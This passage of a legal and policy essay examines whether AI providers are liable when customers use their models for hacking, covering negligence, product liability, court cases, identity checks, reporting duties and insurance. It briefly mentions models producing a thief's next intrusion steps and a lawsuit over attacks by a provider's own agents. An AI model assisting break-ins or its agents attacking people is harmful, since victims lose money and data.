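The failure of care is the easiest part to show. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a review costs $25 and, if the account is malicious, has a 50% chance of preventing a $100,000 loss. The review is then worthwhile if more than one in 2,000 flagged accounts is malicious, a rate that even a crude filter can easily exceed. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly suspending honest customers, but failing to review a flagged account for four days is still hard to defend.

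The duty is much harder to establish, because American courts don't usually make people protect strangers from somebody else's crimes. The wholesaler would argue that the provider did more than fail to stop the crime, since its computers were producing the thief's next steps. It might compare the provider to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. Courts call this negligent entrustment, but they have mostly applied that doctrine to physical objects such as cars and guns.

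It matters whether the provider could foresee the theft. Every provider can foresee that some customer will misuse its model, but a flag on one account while the theft is under way gives it much more specific warning. The flag also helps the wholesaler answer the objection that the thief's choice, not the provider's delay, caused the loss. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but generally not if it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against.

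The provider could still argue that a banned thief would have switched to a downloadable model. A civil court normally decides such questions by what is more likely than not. If there was a 60% chance that the thief would have succeeded anyway, the wholesaler might recover nothing, even though a prompt ban would have given it a 40% chance of avoiding the theft.

The type of loss may be the largest obstacle. Many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover the income they lost. The wholesaler's bills also look purely financial, unless it can persuade a court that the theft damaged its property. I expect it to lose in most states, either for this reason or because the provider owed it no duty, even if the provider was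 plainly careless.

**Product liability** makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. American courts haven't settled whether an AI service is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but that case didn't involve hacking. Product liability also fits the wholesaler's case poorly, because the software worked and the staff didn't act on it.

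The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this question by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so the wholesaler would get nothing. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted personal data, but not data that a thief copied without damaging.

**Knowing assistance** requires far more than delay. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes the thief. To convict the provider of aiding the crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew about the crime and meant to help. A flag that nobody read doesn't prove knowledge. A manager who told staff not to open flagged accounts because the customers were paying well would be in more legal danger, since courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. The Act lets some victims sue, but it expressly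 rules out suits over negligently designed software.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of civil claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State sued social media companies that had failed to remove the group's accounts. The court found that failing to stop known misuse of a general service wasn't enough to make the companies liable. An AI provider is in a somewhat weaker position than Twitter, because its model does some of the criminal's work. Sellers of wrapper services who advertise to criminals face the greatest legal risk. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking.

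The state AI laws would hardly help the wholesaler. New York's law expressly gives victims no right to sue under it. California's law preserves other legal remedies, so in a suit under other law, the wholesaler could cite the provider's published plan as evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

### Has anyone sued?

Surnow calls the liability of AI providers unsettled and notes that Anthropic faced no legal consequences for the 2025 espionage campaign. Lawsuits after a hack usually target the company that was hacked. Government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect consumers' data, and Equifax settled a similar case in 2019. The wholesaler could therefore have to compensate its customers even if the AI provider pays nothing.

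On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over attacks by its own agents. Neither case concerns whether a provider must pay for a hack that a customer directed, but a ruling on which AI business practices are unfair could influence later claims.

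### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the invented case, that is the provider, because it could have prevented a $100,000 loss with a $25 review, while the wholesaler didn't know the thief existed. The provider also profits from the account. If it never pays for the harm, it has too little reason to hire enough reviewers.

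The best argument against strict duties for providers is that the thief would have used another model anyway. This argument is strong for abilities that anyone can download, but much weaker for the newest abilities, which downloadable models don't have yet. Legislators could therefore reserve the strictest duties for models that are clearly ahead of the open-weight ones. Even with older models, a provider that sees a theft in progress can warn the victim, which wouldn't happen if the thief used a downloaded model.

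A provider that is liable for every missed attack will want to keep and read more of its customers' conversations. It will also refuse more requests, since it would be liable for helping a thief but not for turning away an honest security tester. A law that imposes this liability should therefore also give customers a quick way to appeal refusals.

Software makers share the responsibility when an attack exploits a flaw in what they sold. Surnow compares insecure software to unsafe cars, and notes that SolarWinds escaped liability for a large 2020 attack that spread through its product. The EU has begun to make manufacturers more responsible. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the act's security requirements start in December 2027. But better software wouldn't have helped a wholesaler whose employee gave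 away a password. And when two companies were both careless, a court can divide the loss between them.

These arguments support a narrow duty better than a broad one. The law can reasonably require providers to investigate a specific warning promptly and act on what they find, but it would be unfair to hold them liable for every hack in which somebody used their model.

A provider that does no monitoring would never receive a warning, so such a duty alone would make it safer in court than a careful competitor. The law would also have to require a reasonable level of monitoring.

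### Identity checks

Banks must verify who their customers are, and some legislators have wanted similar rules for AI. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers who could train an advanced model. That would have done little to stop hackers, who don't need to train a model because they rent finished ones.

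A rule aimed at hacking would require identity checks for access to a model's most sensitive abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already check some of these users voluntarily, and a legal requirement would stop a competitor from winning customers by skipping the checks. Extending the rule to everyone who uses a chatbot would burden a billion honest people and exclude some who lack suitable documents, while criminals could still use stolen accounts.

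Identity rules could also simplify liability. Surnow points out that American gun makers are generally immune from claims over shootings but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on sales. If the law specified exactly whom an AI provider must check, a court could decide whether the provider had done so, which is much easier than working out from scratch what a careful provider would do.

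### What should a provider report?

Under the state laws, a provider could help uncover hundreds of break-ins in a year without having to report any of them. A lower threshold would be practical. In Anthropic's year-long study, about 54 of the banned accounts had sought help moving through a victim's network, so reporting each one would mean roughly one report a week. Meserole warns against sending officials more information than they can use, and limiting the rule to attacks on identifiable victims would address that concern.

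An AI provider that discovers a hack should notify the victim before it notifies the government. The victim needs to know while it can still disconnect the server, whereas the government can wait a week. Anthropic notified affected organisations in 2025, though no law required it to. A legal duty to notify victims would need an exception for cases in which police ask for a short delay.

Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that regulators require developers to report how much their models help attackers, and that AI companies help build a shared database linking misuse of models to attacks. Both measures would make it easier to judge whether a safeguard works. Companies will share more if their reports stay confidential, and the California and New York laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public still needs totals, which both states plan to publish yearly.

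### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. For providers, the conditions might include reviewing serious flags within a day, warning identifiable victims and passing an outside audit. This would remove the legal penalty for monitoring, because a provider that monitored and acted in time would face less legal risk than one that never monitored. The conditions would need regular updates, or companies would keep following conditions written for older models.

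Security researchers need legal protection too. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the department can change this policy, which also doesn't stop private companies from suing. A statute could protect researchers who test a provider's safeguards and report what they find.

Insurance would help small victims most, because they can rarely afford to sue. If the wholesaler has its own cyber insurance, the insurer pays the $100,000 and can then decide whether to try to recover it from the provider. An insurer with thousands of such clients has the money to bring a test case. Legislators could also make providers carry liability insurance, and insurers would then charge less to providers with better safeguards. However, one weakness in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims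 in the same week, and insurers are especially reluctant to cover that kind of risk.

The US dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys insurance, and since 1975 all operators have had to contribute to a shared pool if the damages from one accident exceed that insurance. A similar fund, financed by a levy on AI providers, could pay small firms a fixed share of their recovery costs without making them prove which model the thief had used. New York already plans to divide the cost of its new oversight office among large developers, so a system for collecting such a levy will soon exist. The levy would have to be higher for companies that ignored warnings, because otherwise it would not reward the more careful providers.
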